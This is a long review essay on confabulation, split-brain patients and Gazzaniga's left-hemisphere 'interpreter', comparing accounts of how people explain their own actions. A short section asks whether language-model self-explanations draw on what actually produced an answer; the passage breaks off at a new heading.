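# Split-brain patients, confabulation and language models: is explaining one's actions the work of a separate system?

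## What it would take to show that explaining and doing are separate

If a doctor asks a woman why she raised her arm, does her answer draw on the process that raised it, or does some other process work out a reason afterwards?

In daily life it is hard to tell whether people know why they acted or infer a reason as an observer would, because both routes usually lead to the same answer. If a woman waves because she wants to, she will say so, and anyone watching would have guessed the same. Brain damage and laboratory tricks sometimes make the two answers differ. Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, mentions a patient whose arm moves because an examiner stimulates part of her cortex. She explains that she felt like stretching it, which is plausible but wrong.

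Neurologists have collected cases of confabulation since the early 1900s. The best known come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons treated their epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga inferred from these cases that the left half contains an "interpreter", a system that explains a person's own actions and feelings using the information it has. Other cases come from people with paralysis or memory loss, from healthy volunteers, and lately from language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which readily give reasons for their answers when users ask.

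### What counts as confabulation

A confabulation is a false account that someone has made up but sincerely believes. German neurologists first used the word for the invented memories of patients with what is now called Korsakoff syndrome, a severe and lasting memory loss caused by a lack of thiamine, often after years of heavy drinking. Over the twentieth century, researchers extended the term to people who deny that they are blind or paralysed, split-brain patients, and healthy people.

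Unlike a confabulator, a liar knows the truth, so experimenters can test whether a patient knows it. *Self-Deception and Confabulation* (Hirstein, 2000) describes a study of patients with anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own disability, in this case a paralysed left arm. The experimenter offered them $10 for tying a shoe, which takes two hands, or $5 for screwing in a light bulb, which takes one. They all chose the shoe and failed. Patients who knew they had the same paralysis chose the bulb. Anyone only pretending to have two working arms had a good reason to take the easier $5.

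Guessing is different again, because a person who guesses knows that they could say "I don't know" instead. Hirstein and his co-workers measured unwillingness to admit ignorance by dividing the number of wrong answers by the combined number of wrong and "don't know" answers. Suppose two people each get four out of ten hard questions right. One says "I don't know" to five of the rest and gets one wrong, for a score of 1/6. The other gets all six wrong and scores 1. A bold guesser would score just as high as a confabulator, so researchers also need some evidence that the person is sincere.

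Ordinary error is the hardest to separate from confabulation. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) adapts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson. She imagines two shoppers who each pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it for that reason, although her belief about its brightness was false. Roberto chose it because of its position, so only he is wrong about why he chose, and only he confabulates.

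Several writers think a claim need not be false to be a confabulation. If a Korsakoff patient who has named the wrong day four times in a row says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, Hirstein would still count the answer as a confabulation. On his account, a person confabulates when they make a claim and confidently believe it, but the claim is ill-grounded and they don't know this when they should. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that ill-groundedness is also the wrong criterion, at least for memory. He holds that a confabulated memory lacks the right causal history, so the person would "remember" the same thing whatever had actually happened.

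Bernecker's condition for memories also works well for reasons. A reason is suspect if the person would have given it no matter what had caused the action. Whether the reason is false still matters in practice, because an observer can't tell from a true explanation which route produced it.

### Damage and disconnection

*‘I Can See Letters but Cannot Read Sentences’* (Gnieber, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 66-year-old woman who, after a stroke, could write full, grammatical sentences but could not read them moments later. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation: one ability fails and another survives. On its own, it is limited evidence of two systems, because reading may be the harder task, and any damage to a single shared system would then impair it first.

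A double dissociation, in which some people have one ability impaired but not the other and other people show the reverse, rules out the possibility that either ability is just a harder version of the other. The classic example is language. After damage towards the front of the left hemisphere, some people understand what they hear but can barely speak, while others with damage further back speak fluently but understand little.

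An ability can also fail in two ways. The system responsible for it may be damaged, or it may be healthy but cut off from another healthy system that it needs. Gnieber and colleagues explain their patient's case mostly as a disconnection, because her right visual cortex still processed the page but the stroke had probably interrupted the fibres that carry such information to the language areas on the left. Even this textbook example is not purely a disconnection. *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, a recent review, notes that one of the regions involved is specialised for strings of letters and does not just relay signals.

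The neurologist Norman Geschwind distinguished the two failures by asking for the same information in a way that didn't require speech. Geschwind (1965), in *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man*, describes a man who held a half-dollar in his left hand, out of sight, and called it a cigarette lighter. Asked whether it had corners, he said, "Oh, yes, there's one, there's another." Yet with the same hand he could draw the objects he had misnamed, or pick them out of a group. His sense of touch was fine, but information from it was not reaching his speech. Another patient, who was confused but not disconnected, also confabulated bizarre names for things in his hand, but he could not pick them out afterwards.

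Geschwind concluded that what the first kind of patient reports about his own mind may be worthless to the examiner, because he cannot introspect on a piece of brain that has no link to speech. It is less clear why the patient invents an answer instead of reporting a blank. Geschwind suggested that the speech area needs a signal even to report a blank. On his account, if the primary visual cortex is destroyed, neighbouring areas can still signal darkness to the speech area, but if the connecting fibres are gone, the speech area receives no signal at all. This never happens in a healthy brain, and the speech area reacts to noise. Geschwind acknowledged that this mechanism was highly speculative.

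### Three accounts of a wrong reason

On the *separate-system account*, when someone gives a confident and mistaken reason for an action, the reason came from a distinct system whose job is to explain, and which has limited access to the systems that cause behaviour. Gazzaniga's interpreter is the standard version. If the account is right, brain damage should be able to remove only the ability to explain, and cutting the explaining system off from a source of information should be enough to cause confabulation in a person of otherwise sound judgment. Geschwind, whose own explanations relied on cut connections, recognised that this style of argument is risky because one can always invent a new pathway to match each new difference in behaviour.

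According to the *inference account*, people work out why they acted much as they work out why a neighbour acted, by applying general reasoning to whatever evidence they have, so no special explainer is needed. Bortolotti attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Peter Carruthers. It predicts that an observer with the same evidence would offer the same reason, mistakes included, and that a person who loses the ability to explain their own actions will also struggle to explain other people's. A strict version rules out privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own states that an observer with the same outside evidence would lack.

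According to the *failed-checking account*, everyone produces doubtful candidate stories, and healthy people reject most of them before they speak. In Hirstein's version, damage first removes a source of knowledge, such as memory or the sense of one's own body, and further damage then disables the processes that would have rejected the bad answer. *Confabulation and delusion*, Langdon's review of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction*, calls the two faults a knowledge error and a checking error. The account predicts that people with only a knowledge error will admit that they don't know. Consistent with this, patients whose damage is confined to the rear parts of the memory system, with the frontal lobes intact, freely admit that they cannot remember.

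One objection to this account comes from studies cited in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*. Patients with one spontaneous form of confabulation did no worse on tests of executive function, the general ability to plan and monitor, than equally forgetful patients who did not confabulate. If these patients have lost the ability to check their claims, that ability must be narrower than executive function as a whole. Hirstein allows for this, since he suspects that the brain has many monitors, each covering only some kinds of information.

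Metapsychology's *Brain Fiction*, another review of the book, raises the other objection. Some confabulations are perfectly plausible, so there is no reason to suppose that a working check would have stopped them. Hirstein gives the example of a former office worker, twenty years retired, who reports that he spent yesterday doing the year-end inventory. A stranger would believe him. He should know better only if he can recall his retirement while he is answering. If he can't, his checking may work properly but lack the memory that would contradict his answer.

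Several researchers combine the accounts. Hirstein pointed out in 2000 that an interpreter explains where a split-brain patient's story comes from but not why the patient fails to notice that it is false. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014), a review that Gazzaniga co-wrote, proposes that the left hemisphere specialises in forming hypotheses and the right in rejecting bad ones. If so, cutting the corpus callosum both deprives the left hemisphere of information it needs to explain the patient's actions and separates it from the hemisphere that would reject its bad explanations.

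### Five tests

A case that is to show a separate explaining system should meet five conditions.

1. Someone outside knows the true cause of the behaviour. Without that, a good confabulation passes for the truth. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* includes the case of MG, who was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and that a neurologist had noticed he had problems too. There was no friend, and the radiologist suspected nothing.
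2. The explainer lacks that cause. The evidence for this has to be independent of the wrong answer, or the argument runs in a circle. Geschwind's patient supplies some: his right hand, which the speaking half of the brain controls, could not pick out the object that his left hand had held.
3. The explanation is still fluent and confident. Someone who hesitates, or says "I don't know", has a gap and has noticed it.
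4. Doing and explaining can each fail alone. A confabulator usually supplies half of this, an intact action with a wrong explanation. The other half is a person who can no longer perform the action properly and still explains it correctly.
5. Restoring access makes the explanation accurate. If the missing information gets through and the person drops the story, the trouble lay in what reached the explainer. If the story survives, checking is the likelier culprit.

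Three of these conditions, a known cause, an explainer who does not know it and a confident wrong answer, are compatible with all three accounts. Only independent failure favours a separate system over general inference, and only if the patient can still explain what other people do. Otherwise, reasoning in general has failed. Restored access is most useful for telling a lack of information from a failure of checking.

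### How a language model writes, and explains what it wrote

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and continues it one token at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer recalculates the numbers, which researchers call activations. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets the calculation at one token use the activations at earlier tokens, which is how the model can connect a pronoun to the name it stands for. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. The activations at earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so calculations at later tokens can keep using them.

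A self-explanation is a model's answer, after the fact, to the question of why or how it produced an output. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes it as a further forward pass that starts from the answer already given, and stresses that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever drove the answer. The model might instead put together a likely story from the question and the answer. Many models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, which can affect the answer because it comes first, whereas a later explanation cannot. To keep the two apart, Eftekharizadeh held the answer fixed, asked the model why it had chosen it, and switched off the "thinking" mode of the models that had one, because that mode would have started a new chain of reasoning.

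Showing that the explainer lacks information about the true cause is therefore harder for a language model than for a split-brain patient, because no connection has been cut and the earlier activations are still available. Eftekharizadeh plants a known cause, a sentence reporting that an expert chose a particular wrong option, and then examines explanations that fail to mention it. The omission could mean that the computation that writes the explanation never used the sentence, or that it used the sentence without mentioning it. Recovering the hint from the model's activations, even very accurately, would not settle the question by itself, because the computation that writes the explanation may still not use it.

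## Split-brain patients explaining actions started by the other hemisphere

In split-brain patients, a connection between the hemispheres has been cut, but researchers disagree about how much information still passes between them, and the case for an interpreter depends on the answer.

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Most seizures start in one hemisphere, but in the most violent kind the electrical disturbance soon reaches the other, and the patient may lose consciousness and fall. According to Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), a surgeon named van Wagenen performed the first series of these operations around 1940, on 28 patients by one count. Akelaitis examined them afterwards and found almost no ill effects, and by mid-century many scientists thought that the corpus callosum did nothing important. Schechter says the findings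 were misleading because van Wagenen had probably left some of the fibres uncut and nobody yet knew how to test one hemisphere at a time. Researchers learned to do that only after 1962, when another surgeon, Vogel, operated on the first of a new group of patients.

Experimenters can show a picture to just one hemisphere because of how the visual system is laid out. When someone looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, whatever is to the left of the dot goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever is to the right goes to the left hemisphere. This is true of each eye, so covering one eye wouldn't isolate a hemisphere. Experimenters instead flash the picture to one side of the dot and remove it before the patient's eyes can turn towards it. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) used a slide projector with an electronic shutter that showed each item for 100 to 150 milliseconds.

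An intact corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres, but in a split-brain patient the information mostly stays in the hemisphere that received it. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech, and each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand. Gazzaniga recalls in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998) that when his group showed the first patients a picture on the left, the patients said they had seen nothing but could easily point to an object like the one in the picture.

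### The shovel and the chicken shed

The best-known explanation came from a boy researchers call P.S. At about age two he had severe convulsions, which doctors traced to the left temporal lobe. He then developed normally until he was ten, when the seizures returned and did not respond to treatment. In January 1976 a surgeon cut his whole corpus callosum.

Gazzaniga and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux flashed P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. He had to point to the pictures that went with what he had seen, choosing from cards in full view. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he replied that it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and you needed a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

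| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture received | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand controlled | Right | Left |
| Card chosen | Chicken | Shovel |
| View of the cards and both hands | Yes | Yes |
| Able to answer aloud | Yes | No |

When the patient was asked, the speaking hemisphere had information about the claw, the cards and the left hand resting on the shovel, but none about the snow. A shovel goes with a chicken shed, so the answer fits all the information that hemisphere had.

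Half of the reply was true, since P.S. did choose the chicken because of the claw. He gave the true reason and the false one together, as if they were equally valid. According to Gazzaniga, the false one came "quick as a flash". He and LeDoux called the ability behind it the interpreter. *The Integrated Mind* (Gazzaniga and LeDoux, 1978) places their work on these patients within a larger argument about how the mind relates to brain mechanisms.

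### Stories that change in the retelling

Gazzaniga's 2000 review in the journal *Brain* collects more examples. In some, the experimenter flashes a command, such as "walk", to the right hemisphere. The patient gets up and starts to leave, and the experimenter asks where he is going. A Macmillan Learning textbook (2024) gives the famous reply that he is going into the house to get a Coke. Another patient felt upset and blamed the experimenter, although the cause was something the experimenter had shown to her right hemisphere.

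A third example, about a patient called J.W., has two versions. Corballis (2003), in *Visuospatial processing and the right-hemisphere interpreter*, writes that J.W. saw a picture of a bell tower on his left. He then chose a bell with his left hand from pictures of four musical instruments, and said he must have heard a bell ringing on his way into the lab. In Gazzaniga's own account, the experimenter flashed "music" to the left hemisphere and "bell" to the right, and J.W. said the last music he had heard came from the bells outside.

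These may be two separate trials. If they are the same one, its details changed in the retelling between close colleagues. In Gazzaniga's version, J.W.'s speaking hemisphere had received the word "music", and he linked it to the bell much as P.S. linked the shovel to the chicken. In Corballis's version, that hemisphere had received no picture, so J.W. had to take his reason from a real or invented memory of that day. If a bell really had been ringing outside, the memory was true, and he was wrong only about its part in his choice.

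Gazzaniga's dates for the idea of the interpreter also vary. In recollections that Miller and Kingstone (2011) published, he says it came 25 years into the study of these patients. In Scientific American, he dates it to almost 20 years before 1998, which is only about 16 years after Vogel's first operation. This slip is harmless, but a similar slip about a trial would matter, because the argument for an interpreter depends on exactly what each hemisphere had received and what the patient then said. For most of these examples, the evidence in circulation is an anecdote about one trial.

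### Gazzaniga's argument

Gazzaniga reasoned roughly as follows. P.S.'s right hemisphere directed his left hand to the shovel, and his left hemisphere had no information about why. P.S. still gave a reason at once and believed it, using information that his left hemisphere did have. So something in the left hemisphere makes explanations without needing access to the true cause. Since the surgeon only cut fibres, whatever makes the explanations was there before the operation and is presumably at work in everyone.

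We can be fairly confident that the right hemisphere chose the shovel, because the shovel matched the snow, which only that hemisphere had seen. Which hand moved isn't enough to show this, since Gazzaniga notes that either hemisphere can move the upper part of both arms. With four cards, a guess would match one time in four, so a single trial proves little, but Gazzaniga reports that patients chose the correct cards easily.

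The command trials are harder to generalise from because they require a right hemisphere that can read. Gazzaniga wrote in 1998 that the first three patients had been unusual, and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. P.S. was even more unusual, because LeDoux and colleagues found that his right hemisphere could answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters, which no other split-brain patient could do. When they asked it what job he would pick, it spelled "automobile race", but he said aloud that he would be a draftsman.

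### How much reaches the speaking hemisphere

The Scrabble tests also provide some of the best evidence that P.S. lacked information when he spoke, and this evidence does not depend on any false explanation. In each trial the experimenter read out a question with a blank in it and flashed the missing words to the right hemisphere. P.S. could spell out a sensible answer, but he could never say the missing words.

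A patient who can't name something may still have some information about it. The operation leaves the connections below the cortex intact, and several findings suggest that they carry some information between the hemispheres. In the 1980s Jeffrey Holtzman found that each hemisphere could direct attention to certain points on the side that the other one sees. Emotion may cross as well. LeDoux and colleagues asked each of P.S.'s hemispheres to rate words as good or bad. He was anxious and aggressive on the day the ratings disagreed, and calm on the day they matched. If feelings cross without their causes, the upset patient who blamed the experimenter had a real feeling and was guessing at its cause.

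The separation between the hemispheres can also weaken with time. In an early test with long exposures, one Californian patient, L.B., named six of eight items on his left, taking about 20 seconds over each answer. J.W. became able to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation. After that, anything he said about his own choices could, in principle, have come from the hemisphere that made those choices.

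One hemisphere can also cue the other from outside the brain, by making a movement or sound that the other perceives. When Gazzaniga's group flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, the patient drew a bow and arrow, and they suspected that the two words had been combined somewhere in the brain. But when they tried "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky above a scraper rather than a skyscraper. One hemisphere had drawn its word, and the other had then taken over the hand and added its own, so the words were combined only on the paper. In the shovel trial, P.S. also used a cue, the sight of his left hand on the shovel, to build his story. Cueing would undermine Gazzaniga's interpretation only if it had also informed the speaking hemisphere about the snow.

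In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on patients with a completely cut corpus callosum who could respond with either hand to things shown on either side, and argued that control of the body remains unified. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that cueing could account for this. The two accounts differ about the route, but on both, some information about the left side of the scene reaches the left hemisphere, at least in some patients. An experimenter who wants to study how the left hemisphere explains actions without the relevant information therefore has to show in each trial that the information did not reach it.

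### A centimetre of fibres

Before brain scans could show whether surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, researchers usually attributed any communication between the hemispheres to pathways below the cortex, though uncut fibres were another possible route. Scans showed that V.P., another patient whose explanations Gazzaniga cites, still had some fibres at both ends of her corpus callosum.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf, Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such remnants are far more important than they had seemed. The team tested a new group of patients, three whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre at the back. This rear part, the splenium, links visual areas, so the team expected BT to do well on vision and badly on everything else.

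They ran simple bedside tests in two forms. In one, a single hemisphere both received the information and controlled the response. In the other, the information had to cross to the other hemisphere. All three patients with complete cuts did well on the first form and mostly failed the second. For example, a patient called TJ was touched on one hand and had to show the matching place on the other. She got 4 of 30 right, fewer than guessing would give. When touch and response involved the same hand, she got 26 of 26.

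BT got 10 of 10 in both forms. He also named four of five objects held out of sight in his left hand, and could tell whether the numbers of fingers shown on his left and right were the same. He followed spoken instructions with his left hand as well as with his right. A companion study by Tyler Santander and colleagues, which Bekir and colleagues summarise, found that the resting activity of his two hemispheres was coupled much as it is in people with an intact corpus callosum.

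The patients with complete cuts are evidence against the objection that information crosses unnoticed through pathways below the cortex. All four patients had these pathways intact, but only BT passed the tests, so the pathways alone do not carry enough information to name an object or match a touch. The numbers are small, though. NR, who had a complete cut, named three of five objects in his left hand, just short of the usual threshold for beating chance, so his result can't rule out partial transfer.

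BT's results are a problem for the idea of a disconnected explainer, because an almost complete cut may leave no disconnection at all. An older case of confabulation can therefore support the idea only if a scan shows that the cut left no fibres. For instance, if enough of V.P.'s fibres still worked, the true reason could have reached her speaking hemisphere, and a false explanation would need some other cause. Bekir and colleagues also suggest that abstract concepts, rather than raw sensation, may cross between BT's hemispheres. Abstract concepts would be enough for an accurate explanation, since P.S. would have needed only the idea of snow.

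BT's hemispheres may not always have communicated so well. The team first tested him almost six years after his operation, by which time his brain may have reorganised around the remaining fibres. Doctors who tested another patient with only a splenium within six months of surgery did find selective problems. Bekir and colleagues also consider whether a remnant below a certain size is too small to support such a recovery.

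Bekir and colleagues did not test whether any of the four patients could explain their own actions. The closest they came was an incident in which TJ tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Her right hand could not even arrange four blocks into a square, and after some effort she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then completed five of six patterns. They see a possible sign of the interpreter in this incident but call it anecdotal.

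TJ's case differs from the shovel trial because she was explaining a failure by the hand that her speaking hemisphere controlled, so she had no action by the right hemisphere to account for. Someone who suddenly can't copy a simple pattern might also reasonably wonder about their eyesight.

An experiment could test Gazzaniga's argument by flashing the claw and the snow to TJ and BT and asking both why they chose the shovel. If a lack of information causes the false stories, BT should mention the snow. If he talked about a chicken shed even though he could name the snow scene, a lack of information could not explain his story.

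### How often patients invent a reason

Gazzaniga's argument depends on the false explanations being typical. None of the popular accounts reports how often experimenters asked patients to explain themselves, how often the patients invented a reason, or how often they said they didn't know. In Macmillan Learning's textbook, the walking patient improvises an explanation instead of admitting ignorance. *Our Divided Brain*, a chapter from the same publisher, describes a different reaction. After experimenters flashed a picture of a spoon to the right hemisphere, patients felt hidden objects with the left hand and picked out the spoon. When told this was correct, a patient might ask in bewilderment how he could possibly have done it.

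J.W. did not always offer an explanation right away either. In one trial in Gazzaniga's review, with the word "telephone", he first answered "No" and only afterwards blamed pills.

When asked what they perceived, split-brain patients also say quite readily that there was nothing. The first patients said they had seen nothing on the left. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could show exactly where someone had touched it. So the speaking hemisphere does not always invent an answer when it lacks information. Some patients do invent perceptions, as Geschwind's patient with the half-dollar did, but the usual reply is that there was nothing there.

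The difference may arise because P.S. could see his hand on the shovel, and the question "why did you point to that?" assumed that he had a reason. The patient with the spoon was feeling hidden objects and could see nothing that suggested a reason. If this is right, patients should invent more explanations when they can see what their left hand has done than when a screen hides it. Two textbook anecdotes can't establish this, but an experimenter could easily test it.

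### Unusual brains

Another objection to Gazzaniga extending his account to everyone else is that these patients' brains were unusual before the surgery. Myers (1984) lists the main worries: the small number of patients, the differences between them, and the possible effects of long-term epilepsy and of the surgery itself. Myers nevertheless thinks the patients are probably representative, because both hemispheres are intact and the surgeons operated long after language had developed in its usual place in the brain.

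This defence works poorly for P.S., who had his first convulsions at about two. Early damage on the left may explain why his right hemisphere had so much language. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case shows what can exist in a right hemisphere, and that normal ones may be different. His false explanation came from his left hemisphere, the usual side for speech, so his unusual right hemisphere matters less for claims about the interpreter than for claims about a second mind. But his seizures had also begun on the left, so his left hemisphere may not have been normal either.

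The examples in Gazzaniga's review come from a handful of people. They show that a person can confidently give a false reason for an action when the true reason is in the other hemisphere. But they are too few to show how common this is among split-brain patients, let alone how much of ordinary self-explanation works the same way.

### What the cut separates

Even if every trial happened exactly as Gazzaniga reports, the trials might not show that a dedicated system explains our actions. An onlooker who saw the claw, the chicken and the shovel but not the snow might well have given the chicken shed as the boy's reason for pointing to the shovel. On the inference account, P.S. reached the same explanation from the same evidence, and the only strange part is that he was reasoning about his own hand. The published descriptions of the shovel trial do not include such onlookers, so they can't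 show whether P.S. did anything that an observer would not.

Split-brain surgery can't show whether the interpreter is separate from general reasoning, because it leaves speech, general reasoning and any interpreter together in the left hemisphere. Corballis notes that this hemisphere keeps all of its language and its capacity for solving problems and forming hypotheses. Gazzaniga had a further reason for thinking the interpreter was separate. He believed that the brain is a collection of specialised devices with no general problem-solver, so an ability to explain would naturally have its own device. The shovel trial does not establish that general view.

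Split-brain surgery cuts fibres but leaves every region of the cortex in place, so it cannot produce a patient who has lost the ability to explain their own actions and can still explain other people's. Gazzaniga and his colleagues instead argued for a specialised system by comparing the two hemispheres on tasks where a tendency to look for explanations helps or hurts performance.

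## Whether the interpreter belongs to the left hemisphere

Asking split-brain patients why they did something can't show which hemisphere makes explanations, because in most of them only the left can answer aloud, and any reasons the right made up would go unheard. Gazzaniga and his colleagues therefore chose tasks that each hemisphere can do without speaking. But none of these tasks has patients explain their own actions, so the results bear on the story about the chicken shed only if the habit the tasks measure is the one that produced it.

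### Guessing what comes next

In 2000, George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga asked two split-brain patients to guess repeatedly which of two events would happen next. The order was random, but one event was more common. Suppose a shape appears at the top of a screen on 80% of trials and at the bottom on the other 20%. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time, and no other strategy does better on average, because the exceptions can't be predicted. Psychologists call always guessing the more common event "maximising".

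Instead, people often guess "top" on about 80% of trials and "bottom" on about 20%, which psychologists call probability matching. Their guesses are unrelated to the order of events, so they are right about the top on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials and about the bottom on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 68% in total. In general, if the more common event has probability p, matching is right on a fraction p² + (1 − p)² of trials, which is (1 − p)(2p − 1) less than the p from always guessing that event. The difference is 12 percentage points when p is 80% and also when it is 70%.

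The patients' left hemispheres matched, while their right hemispheres used the better strategy and maximised. Wolford's team took the matching as a sign that the left hemisphere was looking for a rule. Someone who suspects that "bottom" follows every fourth "top" will guess "bottom" at those points and will usually be wrong. Maximising needs no rule, but it doesn't prove insight into randomness, since other species consistently maximise, as Miller, Valsangkar-Smyth and colleagues (2005) note in *Brain activations associated with probability matching*.

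There is some evidence that people who match are looking for patterns. Miller and colleagues' healthy volunteers said afterwards that they had been searching for one, while a volunteer who maximised said he had realised early on that he only had to keep choosing the more common event. The same group had also found that people switch from matching to maximising when they do a demanding memory task at the same time. This makes sense if looking for a pattern requires remembering the last few events.

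But people can match probabilities without having any theory about the sequence. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) attributes the behaviour mainly to two simpler habits, trying the poorer option now and then and giving extra weight to the latest outcomes. A difference between the hemispheres in either habit might have produced the same guesses from the patients.

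Researchers also dispute that people match at all, as in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*. In the experiments in *Rational After All*, adults chose the more common option more often than matching predicts, though not every time, and 20 baboons tended to maximise. Both tendencies grew stronger with time. If healthy people move towards maximising with practice, the two hemispheres may differ only in how quickly they do so, and the results of two patients are not enough to rule that out.

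### Faces and brain scans

The guessing task came out differently when the events were faces. In *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005) asked one split-brain patient to guess which of two types of face he would see next. They chose faces because this patient processed them mainly in his right hemisphere. His right hemisphere matched and his left did not. The left hemisphere's guesses may mean little, since it may have had trouble telling the two types apart, but that doesn't explain why the right hemisphere matched. If matching is the sign of an interpreter, this patient had one in his right hemisphere, at least for faces.

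Miller and colleagues then looked for the interpreter by scanning the brains of 22 healthy volunteers. The volunteers alternated between guessing where a shape would appear, with the top correct on 70% of trials, and reporting where a shape had just appeared. The difference in brain activity between the two tasks should show what guessing adds. Eighteen volunteers matched, guessing "top" 69% of the time on average, and four maximised. The eighteen showed extra activity mostly on the right, although the team had expected it mostly on the left because of the split-brain results.

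But guessing also involves remembering recent trials, and remembering locations is known to engage the right hemisphere more. To control for this, the team gave ten of the matchers a harder comparison task, reporting where the shape had appeared three trials earlier. When the team compared guessing with this task, all the right-sided activity disappeared, so it had probably come from remembering the sequence rather than searching for a rule in it.

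This makes the scans easier to reconcile with a left-hemisphere interpreter, but they don't support one, because they showed no left-sided activity that could be its work. Miller and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may always be active, so that comparing two tasks cancels out its activity, or that the scanner was not sensitive enough. This method would miss an always-active interpreter in either hemisphere. Miller and colleagues also allow that, with more patients, some right hemispheres might match. Although Miller and Wolford had both worked on the original study, they and their co-authors now called a strictly left-hemisphere interpreter "questionable".

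Brain scans from other tasks do suggest that the interpreter is in the left hemisphere. Marinsek and colleagues describe a study in which people watched films of magic tricks, along with similar films that ended either as expected or with an unrelated surprise. Only a region at the front of the left hemisphere was more active for the tricks, perhaps because the viewers were trying to explain them. Marinsek and colleagues also warn that a more active region may just be working less efficiently. Results from patients are still important because a scan can't show that a task depends on the more active hemisphere.

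### Seeing a cause and working one out

An explanation usually names a cause, and Gazzaniga and Smylie tested whether each hemisphere of split-brain patients could work one out. They showed one hemisphere a pair of objects, such as a match and a log, and the patient pointed to a picture of what the two would produce together. The choices were a bonfire, a woodpile and a lit cigarette. A patient who chose by association alone could easily pick the woodpile, which goes with the log, or the cigarette, which goes with the match. According to Marinsek and colleagues, both hemispheres had a good vocabulary, but only the left could pick the bonfire.

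Roser, Fugelsang and colleagues (2005), in *Dissociating Processes Supporting Causal Perception and Causal Inference in the Brain*, distinguished inferring a cause from seeing one. They tested the split-brain patients J.W. and V.P. and six healthy students, tracking their eyes to make sure each display reached only one hemisphere. In one experiment, one ball rolled up to another, which then moved off. Most people see the first ball push the second if the second moves at once, but the impression fades if there is a gap between the balls or a short delay. Participants pressed a button to say whether the first ball had caused the second to move.

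| Collisions judged causal | Right hemisphere | Left hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| J.W., no delay | 84% | 63% |
| J.W., delay of 240 milliseconds | 24% | 68% |
| V.P., no delay | 96% | 68% |
| V.P., delay of 240 milliseconds | 6% | 56% |

The right hemispheres behaved much like the healthy students, whereas the delay made little difference to the left hemispheres.

The other experiment used a red switch, a green switch and a box that could light up. In a typical trial, the box might light up when the red switch moves alone, stay dark when the green one moves alone, and light up both times they move together. The light has then come on for two of the green switch's three movements, so anyone who only counts coincidences might think the green switch turns it on. To rule that out, one has to notice that the box stayed dark when the green switch moved alone. Two-year-olds can solve a similar puzzle.

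Here only the left hemispheres gave sensible answers. J.W. also tried an easier version, in which only one switch moved at a time. His left hemisphere got 98% right and his right hemisphere got 51%, which is no better than guessing.

Poor memory is an unlikely reason for the right hemisphere's failure. In earlier tests, J.W.'s two hemispheres were equally good at remembering a sequence of four locations, and each of V.P.'s hemispheres could remember three shapes. A heavy memory load makes healthy people maximise, so poor memory alone could make a hemisphere maximise in the guessing task, but these tests suggest that the right hemisphere's memory is good enough.

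V.P.'s two hemispheres answered so differently that the fibres her surgeon missed can't have been passing the solutions across. The fibres might still sometimes carry other useful information, such as the general idea of a picture, but her results make her a better example of disconnection than the scans alone would suggest.

Roser and colleagues call their result a double dissociation. It shows that seeing a cause and inferring one are separate abilities, but not that explaining oneself is separate from explaining anything else, because the task involved switches and a light on a screen rather than the patients' own actions. The left hemisphere was better at ordinary reasoning from evidence, as the inference account would lead one to expect.

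### An interpreter for vision

The right hemisphere's skill with the colliding balls fits an earlier proposal by Corballis, one of Roser's co-authors. He argued in 2003 that the right hemisphere has its own interpreter, which works out what the eyes are seeing. The image on the retina is flat, and any number of three-dimensional scenes could have produced it, so the visual system has to settle on one.

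Part of his evidence came from two split-brain patients who looked for squares that were not fully drawn. In one display, a white square seems to lie on top of four black discs, hiding part of each, and both hemispheres could see it. In the other, the square seems to lie behind a surface with four round holes, so only its corners show and the viewer has to infer its edges. The right hemisphere was considerably better at seeing this second square.

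Another patient watched a line that appeared all at once between two dots of different colours. People tend to see such a line grow out of the dot that matches its colour. The patient's right hemisphere was more prone to this illusion than his left. Corballis interpreted the illusion as a guess about where the line had come from.

If both hemispheres have interpreters, the word covers much more than Gazzaniga's original idea. The right-hemisphere interpreter that Corballis proposed fills in missing edges but doesn't give reasons, and he gives no evidence that it could explain why a hand moved. Calling both of them interpreters is reasonable if it means that the brain often goes beyond its evidence. But the word then no longer refers to a single system, so there is no single answer to where "the" interpreter is.

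### Remembering things that never appeared

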